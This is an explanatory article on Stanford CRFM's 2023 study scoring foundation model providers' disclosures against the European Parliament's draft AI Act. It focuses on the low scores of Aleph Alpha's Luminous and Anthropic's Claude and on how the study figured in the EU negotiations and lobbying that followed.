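# Aleph Alpha and Anthropic in Stanford's 2023 study of compliance with the draft EU AI Act

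## How the study turned a draft law into scores

In June 2023 Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) graded ten AI developers against the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act. The German company Aleph Alpha came last, with 5 points out of 48 for its model Luminous, and the American company Anthropic scored 7 for Claude.

No provider came close to full marks. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) gave their highest score, 36, to BLOOM, an openly released model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project. OpenAI was in the middle with 25, according to DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act*. Only Aleph Alpha, Anthropic and AI21 Labs scored below a quarter of the available points.

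All ten developers make foundation models. These are AI models trained on a broad range of data, and people can adapt them to many tasks, such as translating, summarising or answering questions. A model's provider is the organisation that develops it and makes it available.

### The two companies in mid-2023

Jonas Andrulis, a former manager at Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, formerly of the consultancy Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. They released their language model Luminous in April 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. The funding rounds that Aleph Alpha's *About Us* lists up to mid-2023 total about €28 million, very little for a company that trains large models. Even so, Aleph Alpha's *Luminous* (2023), a press release from February of that year, put the model on a par with the world's leading language models at less than half their size, with 70 billion parameters (the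 numbers that a model learns in training) against about 175 billion. The company sold Luminous to governments and businesses as a route to "digital sovereignty". According to Fortune (2024), it pitched itself as a champion of European values, including transparency and regulatory compliance. That pitch made its last place in a test of transparency under a European law awkward.

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, was younger than Aleph Alpha and had more money. In 2023 VentureBeat described it as a leader in AI safety research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced on 14 March that Claude was more widely available through a chat page and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In May Anthropic raised $450 million from investors including Google and described its mission as putting "safety at the frontier". CRFM graded Claude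 three months after its wider release.

### What the Parliament's draft required

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its own amendments in late 2022. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and sent the file back to committee for negotiations with the other two institutions. These closed negotiations, called the trilogue, settle the final text of an EU law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the first meeting was due on the evening of the vote.

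CRFM published its grades the next day. The Parliament's committees had agreed their text on 11 May, which helps explain the speed. The study graded providers against one institution's negotiating position, which no provider had any duty to meet.

CRFM chose this text because it was the only version so far with separate requirements for providers of foundation models, as Daniel Zhang, one of the study's four authors, explained in Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023). Lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy (2023), that these requirements were perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

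Most of the duties stand in Article 28b of the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023). Before putting a foundation model on the market, a provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets under suitable governance, which included checking the sources for bias;
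- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- cut energy use, once technical standards for this existed, and build in the means to measure and log it;
- write documentation for the downstream companies that build products on the model;
- set up a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. They were to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, to build in safeguards against unlawful content, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

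Seven of the twelve requirements that CRFM graded come from Annex VIII of the draft, which set out what the database entry had to contain. A provider would have had to describe its data sources, the model's capabilities and limitations, the foreseeable risks and the measures against them, the computing power and training time, the results of benchmarks and tests, and the member states where the model was on offer. It would also have had to explain why it could not mitigate any risk it had left unmitigated. The draft made the database free and open to the public.

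The draft had no lighter regime for small firms or open-source releases. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) later compared it with the final Act in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*. They noted that the Parliament had treated all providers equally, with fines of 2 per cent of worldwide turnover or €10 million. The final Act sorts models into tiers and replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

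### From 22 requirements to 12

To find the duties, the CRFM team searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms, followed the cross-references, and then read all 349 pages in order. This produced 22 requirements, of which they dropped ten.

Five of the ten requirements made little sense before the Act applied: registration in a database that did not exist, compliance before market entry, quality management, safeguards against unlawful content, and "appropriate levels" of performance and safety. Two, the provider's name and the model's name, were trivial. The duty to keep documentation for ten years was premature because the industry was less than ten years old. The other requirements already covered a set of general principles. The duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system overlapped with the duty to disclose machine-generated content.

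That left 12 requirements, which Bommasani and colleagues sorted into four groups: data, compute, model and deployment. Each requirement was scored from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 48 points. A companion document, *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance*, contains the scoring rules, which the table summarizes.

| Group | Requirement | Method | What a provider had to publish for 4 points |
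|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | Additive | A general description, the stages of training, the size of each source, specific sources |
| Data | Data governance | By level | An explicit rule that data must pass governance measures |
| Data | Copyrighted data | By level | A detailed separation of copyrighted from other data |
| Compute | Compute | Additive | Model size, training time and hardware, training operations, wider context |
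| Compute | Energy | Additive | Energy use, emissions, method of measurement, steps to reduce them |
| Model | Capabilities and limitations | By level | A detailed discussion backed by evaluations or examples |
| Model | Risks and mitigations | Additive | Risks, mitigations, how well these work, why other risks cannot be mitigated |
| Model | Evaluations | Additive | Accuracy, unintentional harms, intentional harms, other factors such as robustness |
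| Model | Testing | Additive | Internal tests (up to 2 points), outside evaluation, outside adversarial testing |
| Deployment | Machine-generated content | Additive | Disclosure within the provider's own service (up to 3 points), a wider mechanism such as watermarking |
| Deployment | Member states | By level | A detailed account of practice in each EU country |
| Deployment | Downstream documentation | By level | A clear way of getting documentation to downstream companies |

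Compute, for example, had an additive rubric. A provider earned one point for each of four disclosures: the model's size, the training time together with the number and type of chips, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, and context such as who supplied the computing power. A company that published only a parameter count got 1 out of 4, and two graders could hardly disagree about that score.

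Scoring the disclosure of copyrighted data required more judgement. A provider that said nothing about it earned 0 points, and a vague acknowledgement, such as saying the data came from the internet, earned 1. Some grounded discussion of specific copyrighted materials earned 2 or 3, with the choice between them left to the grader. Only a detailed separation of copyrighted from other data earned 4.

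The scoring rules match the draft unevenly. The compute rubric follows Annex VIII closely, but the rubric for member states departs from it. The annex asked for the countries where the model was available, yet on a plain reading of the rubric, a provider that published only that list would have received 2 points out of 4. On energy, Article 28b required providers to be able to measure and log consumption, whereas the study gave points for publishing the figures. Similarly, the draft regulated what a provider did with its data, but the graders could assess only what the provider had written about it. A score below 4 on a requirement would therefore not necessarily have meant a breach, even if the draft had been law.

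Weighting the requirements equally was also a choice, and it meant a provider could earn as many points for naming the countries where its model is on sale as for testing it for malicious use. None of the ten providers earned full marks on risks and mitigations, because none explained why its unmitigated risks could not be mitigated.

### Grading

The graders picked one flagship model from each provider and looked for what the company had disclosed about it. They used only public information, so a provider got no credit for anything it had not published.

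The study's two lead authors each scored all ten providers on all 12 requirements, 120 grades apiece, without consulting each other. To report how well the two sets matched, they used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for luck. Two graders who both hand out a lot of zeros will often coincide by accident, so the raw share of matching grades flatters them. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

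κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The lead authors reached 0.74. If, for illustration, chance would have produced a match on 30 per cent of the grades, a kappa of 0.74 would mean they agreed on about 82 per cent, or about 98 of the 120.

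Bommasani and colleagues call this "substantial" agreement, the usual label for values between 0.61 and 0.80 on a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch. The label matters little. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic paper that uses the same scale, acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary, and 0.74 is only "moderate" on the stricter scale in the review *Medical Diagnostic Tests*. The more serious limitation is that kappa measures only consistency. Two people who misread a law in the same way will agree perfectly, and these two had helped to write the rubrics they were applying. The figure is decent evidence that the rubrics were clear enough to apply, but not that they captured the law.

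All four authors then settled the final scores in a panel discussion. They published a justification for every score and invited the providers to respond.

### The authors' caveats

The draft stated high-level obligations without specifying how to interpret or enforce them, so the researchers based the rubrics on their own expertise on the societal impact of foundation models. They wrote that their reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation", though they hoped it might inform one. Zhang told Tech Brew that the scorecard reflected an interpretation of a draft that contained no specifics about evaluation metrics. The study's online repository, Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, states that "none of this analysis is legally binding" and that the requirements, the providers and their flagship models would probably all look different by 2025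 or 2026, when the researchers expected the Act to take effect.

Two of the caveats concern scope. The study left out duties that other parts of the Act can impose on foundation models, for example when a company builds one into a high-risk system. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that the 12 graded requirements omit "a few of the most substantive" ones, which outsiders had no good way to assess. They do not name them there, but the obvious candidates are the "appropriate levels" of safety and cybersecurity and the safeguards against unlawful content, both among the ten requirements they dropped. They conclude that their scores understate how hard it would be to comply with all 22 requirements, and that providers with poor scores would have even more work to do. They are right about the workload, but a low scorer was not necessarily weak on the ungraded duties too,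 since a company can secure a model well and publish nothing about it.

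## Why Luminous scored 5 and Claude 7

Luminous and Claude scored low mainly because Aleph Alpha and Anthropic had published very little about them by June 2023. Both models were also closed, so customers could send them requests but not download them. Every closed model in the study lost points on training data and computing power, but that explains only part of the result, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was also closed and scored 25.

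### The ten totals

*Counter Turing Test (CT^2)* (2023), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reprints the study's full score table. The totals below combine the data and compute groups because both concern what went into training.

| Model | Provider | Release | Data and compute (of 20) | Model (of 16) | Deployment (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face/BigScience | Open | 19 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
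| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | Open | 19 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 5 | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 3 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Command | Cohere | Closed | 7 | 9 | 7 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Stability AI | Open | 13 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 14 | 5 | 2 | 21 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | Closed | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Closed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

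Only three points separate AI21's Jurassic-2 from Luminous, so the order at the bottom depends on a few judgement calls. Without the deployment group, for example, Luminous would lead Claude 3 to 2.

These three models' place at the bottom is much more secure, because Jurassic-2 trails LLaMA by 13 points. Weighting the study's four groups equally, instead of its 12 requirements, would have left the same three last in the same order. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also matched or beat Claude on every requirement, so no weighting could put Claude ahead of either.

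The next table gives the scores of Luminous and Claude on each requirement, alongside the highest score among the six closed models.

| Requirement | Luminous | Claude | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 0 | 0 | 3 (Command) |
| Data governance | 0 | 0 | 3 (Command, PaLM 2) |
| Copyrighted data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | 1 | 0 | 1 (Luminous) |
| Energy | 0 | 0 | 1 (Command) |
| Capabilities and limitations | 1 | 1 | 4 (GPT-4, PaLM 2) |
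| Risks and mitigations | 0 | 1 | 3 (GPT-4, PaLM 2) |
| Evaluations | 1 | 0 | 4 (GPT-4) |
| Testing | 0 | 0 | 3 (GPT-4) |
| Machine-generated content | 1 | 3 | 3 (five models) |
| Member states | 1 | 2 | 4 (PaLM 2) |
| Downstream documentation | 0 | 0 | 4 (Command, PaLM 2) |

### Luminous

Techzine's *Research*, a news report on the study, lists the same five single points for Luminous. The scores do not show which document earned which point, but some of the matches are easy to work out from the rubric and Aleph Alpha's publications.

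Luminous's single point for compute is the easiest to explain. A parameter count earns one point, and Aleph Alpha's press release of February 2023 gave the model's size as 70 billion parameters. The release contains none of the other three disclosures in the compute rubric, any of which would have earned a second point. The published size is therefore enough to account for the score, although the graders may have found it in another document. This disclosure made Luminous the only closed model with any points for compute.

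Luminous probably got its point for evaluations because of the same press release, which announced a benchmark report comparing it with OpenAI's models, among others, on text classification, text generation, and answering questions about text. The first item in the evaluations rubric is accuracy on several benchmarks. Aleph Alpha could have earned a second point by publishing measurements of the model's bias, potential for malicious use, or robustness.

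On capabilities and limitations, 1 point means a "very generic/vague description". Aleph Alpha's benchmark report gives concrete evidence of what Luminous can do, so the score looks a little harsh, but the requirement also covers limitations, and the press release mentions none. Some discussion of specific tasks or languages that Luminous handled badly would have supported a score of 2.

Aleph Alpha's one point for machine-generated content is harder to interpret. A notice within the provider's own service could earn up to three points, but the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* does not explain what separates one point from three. Six of the ten models received three, so a clearer notice would presumably have raised Aleph Alpha's score. A watermark or similar mechanism that worked outside the company's own service would also have earned a point.

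Luminous's score for member states does not fit the rubric, which defines only 0, 2 and 4 points. The panel may have given partial credit for an incomplete disclosure or compromised between 0 and 2. A plain list of countries would have raised the score to 2. The omission is odd because Aleph Alpha marketed itself on European sovereignty and had already built a chatbot for the city of Heidelberg.

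Luminous scored 0 on the other seven requirements. The first point on each would have taken:

- for data sources, a description as vague as "Internet data";
- for data governance, a passing mention of the subject;
- for copyrighted data, a general acknowledgement that the training data raised the issue;
- for energy, a figure for consumption or emissions, an account of how the company measured them, or steps to reduce them;
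- for risks and mitigations, a list of either;
- for testing, the process and results of significant internal tests, or an evaluation by outsiders;
- for downstream documentation, a general statement that customers should receive information.

Four of these points required no more than a sentence each. Aleph Alpha could have raised its score from 5 to 11, overtaking both Claude and Jurassic-2, by publishing those four sentences along with a list of risks and a list of countries. Because points at the bottom of the scale took so little to earn, a provider that earned almost none of them had published almost nothing on the subjects the graders looked for.

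Luminous's zeros for energy and downstream documentation are debatable. Aleph Alpha's press release claimed that Luminous was twice as efficient as its competitors and used fewer resources in operation. A generous grader might have counted that as a step to reduce energy use, although the release gave no energy figures. Techzine noted that Luminous had already won a contract with HPE GreenLake for Large Language Models, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise service, and Aleph Alpha may well have given such a partner technical documents privately. It would have earned points for stating publicly how customers could obtain those documents, but not for sharing them privately.

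### Claude

Claude earned its 7 points on four requirements. It received 3 for machine-generated content, and no model scored higher. It received 2 for member states, as Greenberg also reported in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* Under the rubric, a provider could earn those 2 points by naming the countries where it prohibited use, so the score does not show that Claude was available anywhere in the EU. To score higher, Anthropic would have had to describe its practice country by country.

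Claude's remaining 2 points were 1 for capabilities and limitations, again for a vague description, and 1 for risks and mitigations. The risks and mitigations score is the most awkward for Anthropic, which presented itself as a leader in safety. Claude received credit for only one of the rubric's four items there, the same as LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, while GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each received 3. Luminous was the only model with 0.

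Anthropic's reputation for safety research could not help much here, because the graders looked for disclosures about Claude itself. A list of the model's main risks and the measures against them would have earned 2 points.

Claude's zero for testing is the one most open to challenge. On 17 March 2023, three days after Claude's wider release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published an update on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude. ARC's evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR, whose website lists the update. The rubric gives one point for outside adversarial testing, with ARC as its example, and GPT-4 scored 3 for testing. The graders may have overlooked the update, or they may have wanted a fuller disclosure from Anthropic itself. On a plain reading of the rubric, Claude had a good case for an eighth point, which would have tied it with Jurassic-2.

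Claude's other zeros are largely on the same requirements as Luminous's, and the same brief statements would have earned the first points. The two exceptions are compute and evaluations, where Aleph Alpha scored one point and Anthropic zero. Anthropic would have matched those scores by publishing a parameter count and accuracy figures on several benchmarks.

Claude scored 18 points below GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from the model group, where GPT-4 earned 14 out of 16 and Claude 2. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its hardware or how its dataset was built, citing competition and safety, so GPT-4 scored just 3 out of 20 on data and compute. But OpenAI published a good deal about what the model could do, how it had tested the model and what risks it had found, which earned GPT-4 its points in the model group. Anthropic could have closed much of the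 12-point gap without revealing how it had trained Claude.

### Open and closed releases

Daniel Zhang, a co-author of the study, told Tech Brew there was a "clear divide" between open and closed models. Open models did better on disclosing the resources used in training, while closed models did better on deployment. The study cites GPT-NeoX, which scored 19 out of 20 for data and compute, and PaLM 2, which scored 11 out of 12 for deployment.

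If Stable Diffusion v2 counts as open, the four open models averaged about 16 points out of 20 for data and compute, and the six closed ones averaged fewer than 3. The lowest open score was 13 and the highest closed score was 7. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that organisations which release their models openly tend to value transparency in general. A company that sells access to a closed model may see its training data as a trade secret or, where the data includes copyrighted work, as a legal liability. The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* also attributes the open models' better documentation to the competitive pressure on commercial providers.

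The evidence that closed models do better on deployment is weaker. They averaged 6 out of 12 and open models 4.5, but the groups overlap a lot. BLOOM, an open model, scored 7, the same as Cohere's closed Command and more than Claude. The two groups have identical averages on two of the three deployment requirements. The whole difference comes from the third, on member states, where all four open models scored 0.

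This helps to explain why Claude and Luminous did not score as well as PaLM 2 on deployment. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a developer who controls access to a model can monitor and influence its use more easily. This control makes disclosure easier, but the company still has to publish something. PaLM 2 scored 3 for machine-generated content, 4 for member states and 4 for downstream documentation, while Claude scored 3, 2 and 0. Luminous scored lower than PaLM 2 on all three.

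Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored 0 for downstream documentation while Google scored 4, a wider gap than on any other deployment requirement. Closed models could still score well, since Command also scored 4 and GPT-4 scored 3. The study called better documentation for downstream developers "low-hanging fruit" and noted that some providers scored worse than others with similar release strategies.

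The best scores by closed models on each requirement add up to 33 out of 48. Of the 15 missing points, 12 are for data and compute, and these are roughly the points that closed developers lost by keeping their training secret. Luminous fell 28 points short of 33 and Claude 26. Release strategy cannot account for those gaps, because each of the points was earned by at least one other closed model.

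### What the points measure

The graders scored published documents. For eight of the 12 requirements, this was close to what the Parliament's draft demanded, because providers would have had to publish the information, seven items in the EU database and one as a summary of copyrighted training data. Luminous and Claude each earned 4 out of 32 points on these eight. If the draft had been in force and the database running, failing to publish this information would itself have broken the rules.

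The other four requirements concern what companies do about data governance, energy, machine-generated content and downstream documentation. A published document is only indirect evidence of this, so the zeros that Luminous and Claude received for data governance do not show whether either company had checked its data for bias.

The points also don't depend on how well a model performs. A provider would have earned a point for publishing measurements of its model's bias even if the results were alarming, but none for excellent results it didn't publish. *A study by Stanford University*, a newsletter article by Kaitchup, notes that developers often train models on data that includes benchmark questions, which inflates the results. The rubric for evaluations gives inflated results as many points as sound ones.

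For this reason the low scores are poor evidence that either model was unsafe. Kevin Klyman, another of the study's authors, told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*) that providers often do not disclose how well their mitigations work, "meaning that we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". His complaint applies to a model with excellent safeguards as much as to one with none. Claude, for example, scored 0 for testing even though an outside body, ARC, had evaluated it.

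Some press coverage missed this distinction. Techzine wrote that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic did not have even a quarter of their models "in order", as if the graders had inspected the models. The study's language encouraged such readings. Its title asks whether providers comply, and its text describes a hypothetical score of 42 as "almost 90% compliance". But a company with 42 points could still be in breach of a duty, and so fail to comply with the law. The totals are a better measure of how much each provider had disclosed than of how close it was to obeying the law.

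Kaitchup objected that the study could only look at models trained and released before the draft appeared, so it could not show how difficult compliance would be. Aleph Alpha had released Luminous 14 months before the Parliament's vote. The objection is fair about difficulty, since what companies publish voluntarily is a poor guide to what they would do under threat of a fine. It does less to excuse the scores, because a company can publish its model's size, data sources and known risks long after release. Energy use is the main exception, because a developer that kept no records during training might struggle to reconstruct the figures.

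Bommasani and colleagues presented the study as a picture of current practice against which to judge what the Act would change. They also argued that compliance was within reach and that many providers could score in the high 30s or the 40s with plausible changes. As evidence, they took the better of the scores for GPT-4 and BLOOM on each requirement, which gave a total of 42. Because this total combines an open developer's account of its training with a closed developer's account of its testing, it shows that almost every disclosure was possible for some provider, but not that a single company would be willing to make them all. For Aleph Alpha and Anthropic, which both sold access to closed models, 33 was the more realistic target.

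## The study in the 2023 negotiations

The finding most useful to lawmakers was the claim by Bommasani and colleagues that providers could already comply with the law. They published it while companies were telling the same lawmakers that the Parliament's rules would be too heavy a burden.

### Was compliance feasible?

The claim is based on taking the higher of BLOOM's and GPT-4's scores on each requirement, which gives a total of 42 out of 48. BLOOM contributed 19 of the 20 points for data and compute, and GPT-4 contributed 14 of the 16 for the model. On deployment, each scored higher than the other on one requirement, and together they reached 9 out of 12.

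The six missing points are a weak objection. Two of them, for instance, are for describing the provider's practice in each EU country, which is clerical work. The more serious problem is that closed developers like OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep their training secret.

Bommasani and colleagues thought full disclosure would be commercially feasible if providers acted together, under industry standards or regulation. A company that reveals its training methods alone gives its rivals an advantage, but if a law binds all of them, each also learns something about the others. This argument is reasonable for trade secrets but weaker for copyright, because a developer that lists copyrighted books in its training data gives the publishers evidence for a lawsuit whether or not its rivals publish lists too. None of the six closed models scored any points on the copyright requirement.

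The ten requirements that CRFM did not grade are a bigger gap. CRFM says in its introduction that it is feasible for providers "to comply with the AI Act", but its calculation covers only 12 requirements, and its more careful conclusion is limited to those. A provider might have to change its model to meet ungraded requirements such as the one on cybersecurity, whereas it could meet many of the graded ones by publishing a document. The study makes a good case that disclosure was feasible but offers no evidence about the other requirements.

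### How people used the study

On 22 June 2023, Clement Delangue cited the study to a US House committee as evidence that open systems can comply better (*Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, 2023). He named Aleph Alpha and Anthropic among the low scorers and his own company, Hugging Face, as the leader.

Klyman and Bommasani discussed their results on The Tech Brief, a podcast from the EU policy news outlet Euractiv. The episode also covered the provisions that developers would find hardest to meet and possible improvements to the law.

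The clearest documented contact with a negotiator was at a panel on 5 July organised by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023), Bommasani presented the findings in a discussion with Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who led its work on the Act. The write-up names Anthropic as one of the providers studied but gives no scores. Bommasani complained that the draft gave researchers no access to models, and Tudorache promised to take up the issue immediately. The final Act does not provide for researcher access, as Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2024.

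Two weeks after the panel, the Brussels think tank Bruegel cited the CRFM study in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023). Bruegel wanted heavier duties for "systemically important" models and lighter ones for the rest, and it cited the study for "useful hints" about how to tell them apart, such as the data sources or the computing resources used in training. It did not mention the study's scores or feasibility argument. It named Anthropic as one of three market leaders whose dominance uniform rules might strengthen.

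Bruegel's paper also thanks Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, and cites his work alongside the study. Bommasani and colleagues thanked Zenner in 2024 for his coverage of the negotiations. These acknowledgements connect the study to people working on the Act, but they don't show what Zenner thought of the scores or whether Voss used them.

Journalists and campaigners used the study more pointedly. About 150 signatories, many of them managers of European companies, had warned in an open letter that the Act would impose disproportionate costs and liability risks on developers of foundation models. Techzine presented the study as scientific support for the opposing view. This was fair on disclosure, but the researchers had not measured costs or liability, the signatories' main complaints.

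Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew almost the opposite lesson in its November report, *Byte by byte* (2023). It cited the providers' poor compliance to explain why technology companies "had reasons to be concerned" about the Parliament's text and lobbied against it. The two uses of the study are compatible, since a company can be able to publish something and still lobby hard against having to. Neither article compared the low scores of Aleph Alpha or Anthropic with what those companies were asking of lawmakers.

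CRFM later said that it had "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the months after the study, but it did not name them or describe what came of the engagement. No negotiator is known to have cited the scores of Luminous or Claude. The study plausibly reached people drafting the law, but any claim that these two scores influenced the text is guesswork.

### Aleph Alpha and the non-paper

Aleph Alpha's part in the negotiations is much better documented. In August 2023 its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2023) listed the AI Act among the subjects on which the company approached German politicians and officials. A later entry in the register (2025) lists its lobbying costs for 2023 as €30,001 to €40,000 and its lobbying staff as about a third of one full-time post.

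Despite that small budget, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). They included Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. In August, Jonas Andrulis attended the German cabinet's retreat at Meseberg. The German group LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves.

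In public, Aleph Alpha was more accommodating. Spain, which then held the presidency of the Council, had proposed three tiers of rules, with stricter duties for "very capable" foundation models, defined by the computing power used to train them. On 24 October, Aleph Alpha, two other AI companies and an industry association responded in a joint statement, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted the idea of tiers but rejected computing power as the test, arguing that it does not correspond to risk and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

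They also made a counter-proposal. Every provider would document its model, including:

- what training data it had collected, and how;
- the model's risks;
- the results of any evaluations;
- the environmental impact;
- the training process, in enough detail for others to replicate it.

Every provider would also have to carry out internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

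This list covers much of what CRFM had looked for in June. Luminous had scored 0 on data sources, risks, energy and testing, and 1 on evaluations and on compute. Four months later, Aleph Alpha proposed that the law require every provider to keep records on all of these subjects. The signatories also blamed the difficulty of assessing foundation models on a lack of transparency about data, training and evaluations.

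However, they did not propose making all of this public. A provider could keep the documentation private and disclose information to the authorities when a problem arose, with safeguards for business secrets. CRFM would have given such a provider no points. Aleph Alpha could therefore sign the statement and still publish very little, as long as it kept the records.

Under the proposal, providers that published the model, the risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Closed providers would face outside red-teaming before release, regular independent audits afterwards, and a duty to give information to downstream companies. Luminous was a closed model, so on a plain reading Aleph Alpha was asking for stricter rules for itself unless it changed its practice. But the proposal made publication "subject to" intellectual property and business secrets, and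 a company that read this clause broadly could withhold a lot, still claim to be open, and avoid the stricter rules.

The German government soon took a position closer to Aleph Alpha's lobby papers than to the company's public statement. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the trilogue on 24 October had brought a tiered approach within reach. At a technical meeting on 9 November, several governments objected to any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early.

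Germany, France and Italy (2023) set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal position document. They opposed "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach, and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The one compulsory element was the model card, a standard fact sheet about a model. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* dates the document to 18 November and reports that the cards would have covered intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that companies would have faced sanctions only after repeated breaches. The non-paper had no equivalent of the outside testing and audits that Aleph Alpha had endorsed for closed models 25 days earlier.

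Sources disagree about how much Aleph Alpha had to do with this. Taylor Wessing wrote that the three governments acted under pressure from national AI companies, and Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) named Aleph Alpha and its French competitor Mistral as the source of the pressure. Neither offers evidence of how the governments reached their decision. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, suggested only that Germany's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha was a likely motive.

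The best evidence that Aleph Alpha influenced the German government is in the meetings and lobby papers reported by Corporate Europe Observatory. Aleph Alpha argued to the government that the risks of AI lie in its applications, and the government adopted that argument. But Microsoft and OpenAI had been making the same argument to EU officials for months, and a government that hoped to build up a domestic AI industry may not have needed much persuading. The record supports the view that Aleph Alpha contributed to the German position, but not that its lobbying was decisive.

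Voss, a conservative who had criticised earlier proposals as too broad, wrote that MEPs could not accept the plan. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties.

### CRFM's compromise proposal

On 19 November, the Commission tried to break the deadlock with a text that kept two tiers but weakened the duties. Stanford CRFM published its own proposal on 1 December, a week before the final deal, and described it as possible common ground between the negotiators rather than its idea of the best regulation.

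In the lower tier, every commercial provider would register its models in a public EU database and publish a transparency report. Most of the report's contents came from the requirements CRFM had graded in June, including data sources, compute, energy, risks and evaluations. Models with a demonstrated impact on society would fall into the upper tier, where providers would have duties on data governance, cybersecurity, red-teaming and outside audits.

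CRFM softened some of the Parliament's wording. Providers would have to explain why they had not mitigated a risk, rather than why it could not be mitigated. CRFM also removed the specific reference to copyrighted works from the requirement to summarize training data. Copyright was the area where it had found the worst compliance.

The proposal also extended the argument from whether providers could disclose to how burdensome disclosure would be. CRFM challenged companies that complained of the burden to name "the specific line items that are especially onerous", and informally rated the cost of each of the 16 items in the basic report. It rated 13 as "minimal cost" and three (data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations) as "some cost". Aleph Alpha and Anthropic had disclosed almost nothing on those three subjects.

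The estimates are useful as a challenge but weak as evidence, because they are the researchers' own judgements, not based on any company's accounts, and they leave out legal staff. CRFM conceded that disclosing data sources might require legal review because of the risk of liability. For a developer worried about copyright claims, that could be the largest cost.

### The two companies and the December deal

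The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Four days later, Aleph Alpha (2023) said it "moderately welcomes" the compromise. It said recent changes had probably prevented overregulation in some areas, but called the emerging requirements "demanding" and warned that undefined legal terms could harm smaller providers like itself. It also declared a "clear ambition" to implement the rules in an exemplary manner. It did not mention the non-paper or its meetings with ministers in the press release. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a later, more direct remark by Andrulis: "A lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line."

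Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report describes the lobbying by Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in detail, but mentions Anthropic only as Amazon's partner. Taylor Wessing, Verfassungsblog and CRFM's survey of where companies, academics and campaigners stood do not mention Anthropic at all. None of these sources records Anthropic attending a meeting in Brussels or taking a position on the Parliament's draft between June and December.

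This fits a later Agence Europe report that lists Anthropic among AI companies that had recently arrived in Brussels. Anthropic may still have taken part in the negotiations, since a company can also work through trade associations or talk to national governments. But there is no basis for saying that it shared Aleph Alpha's objections or supported the Parliament's text.

### What became of the graded duties

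Bommasani and colleagues compared the Parliament's draft and their own proposal with the Act that entered into force in August 2024. The table shows the main differences.

| | Parliament's draft | CRFM's proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | One set of duties for all providers | Two | Two |
| Main test for the upper tier | None | Demonstrated impact | Computing power used in training |
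| Main audience for disclosures | The public | The public | Authorities and downstream companies |
| Summary of training data | Copyrighted data only | Training data in general | Training data in general |
| Model access for outside auditors | No | Yes, in the upper tier | No |

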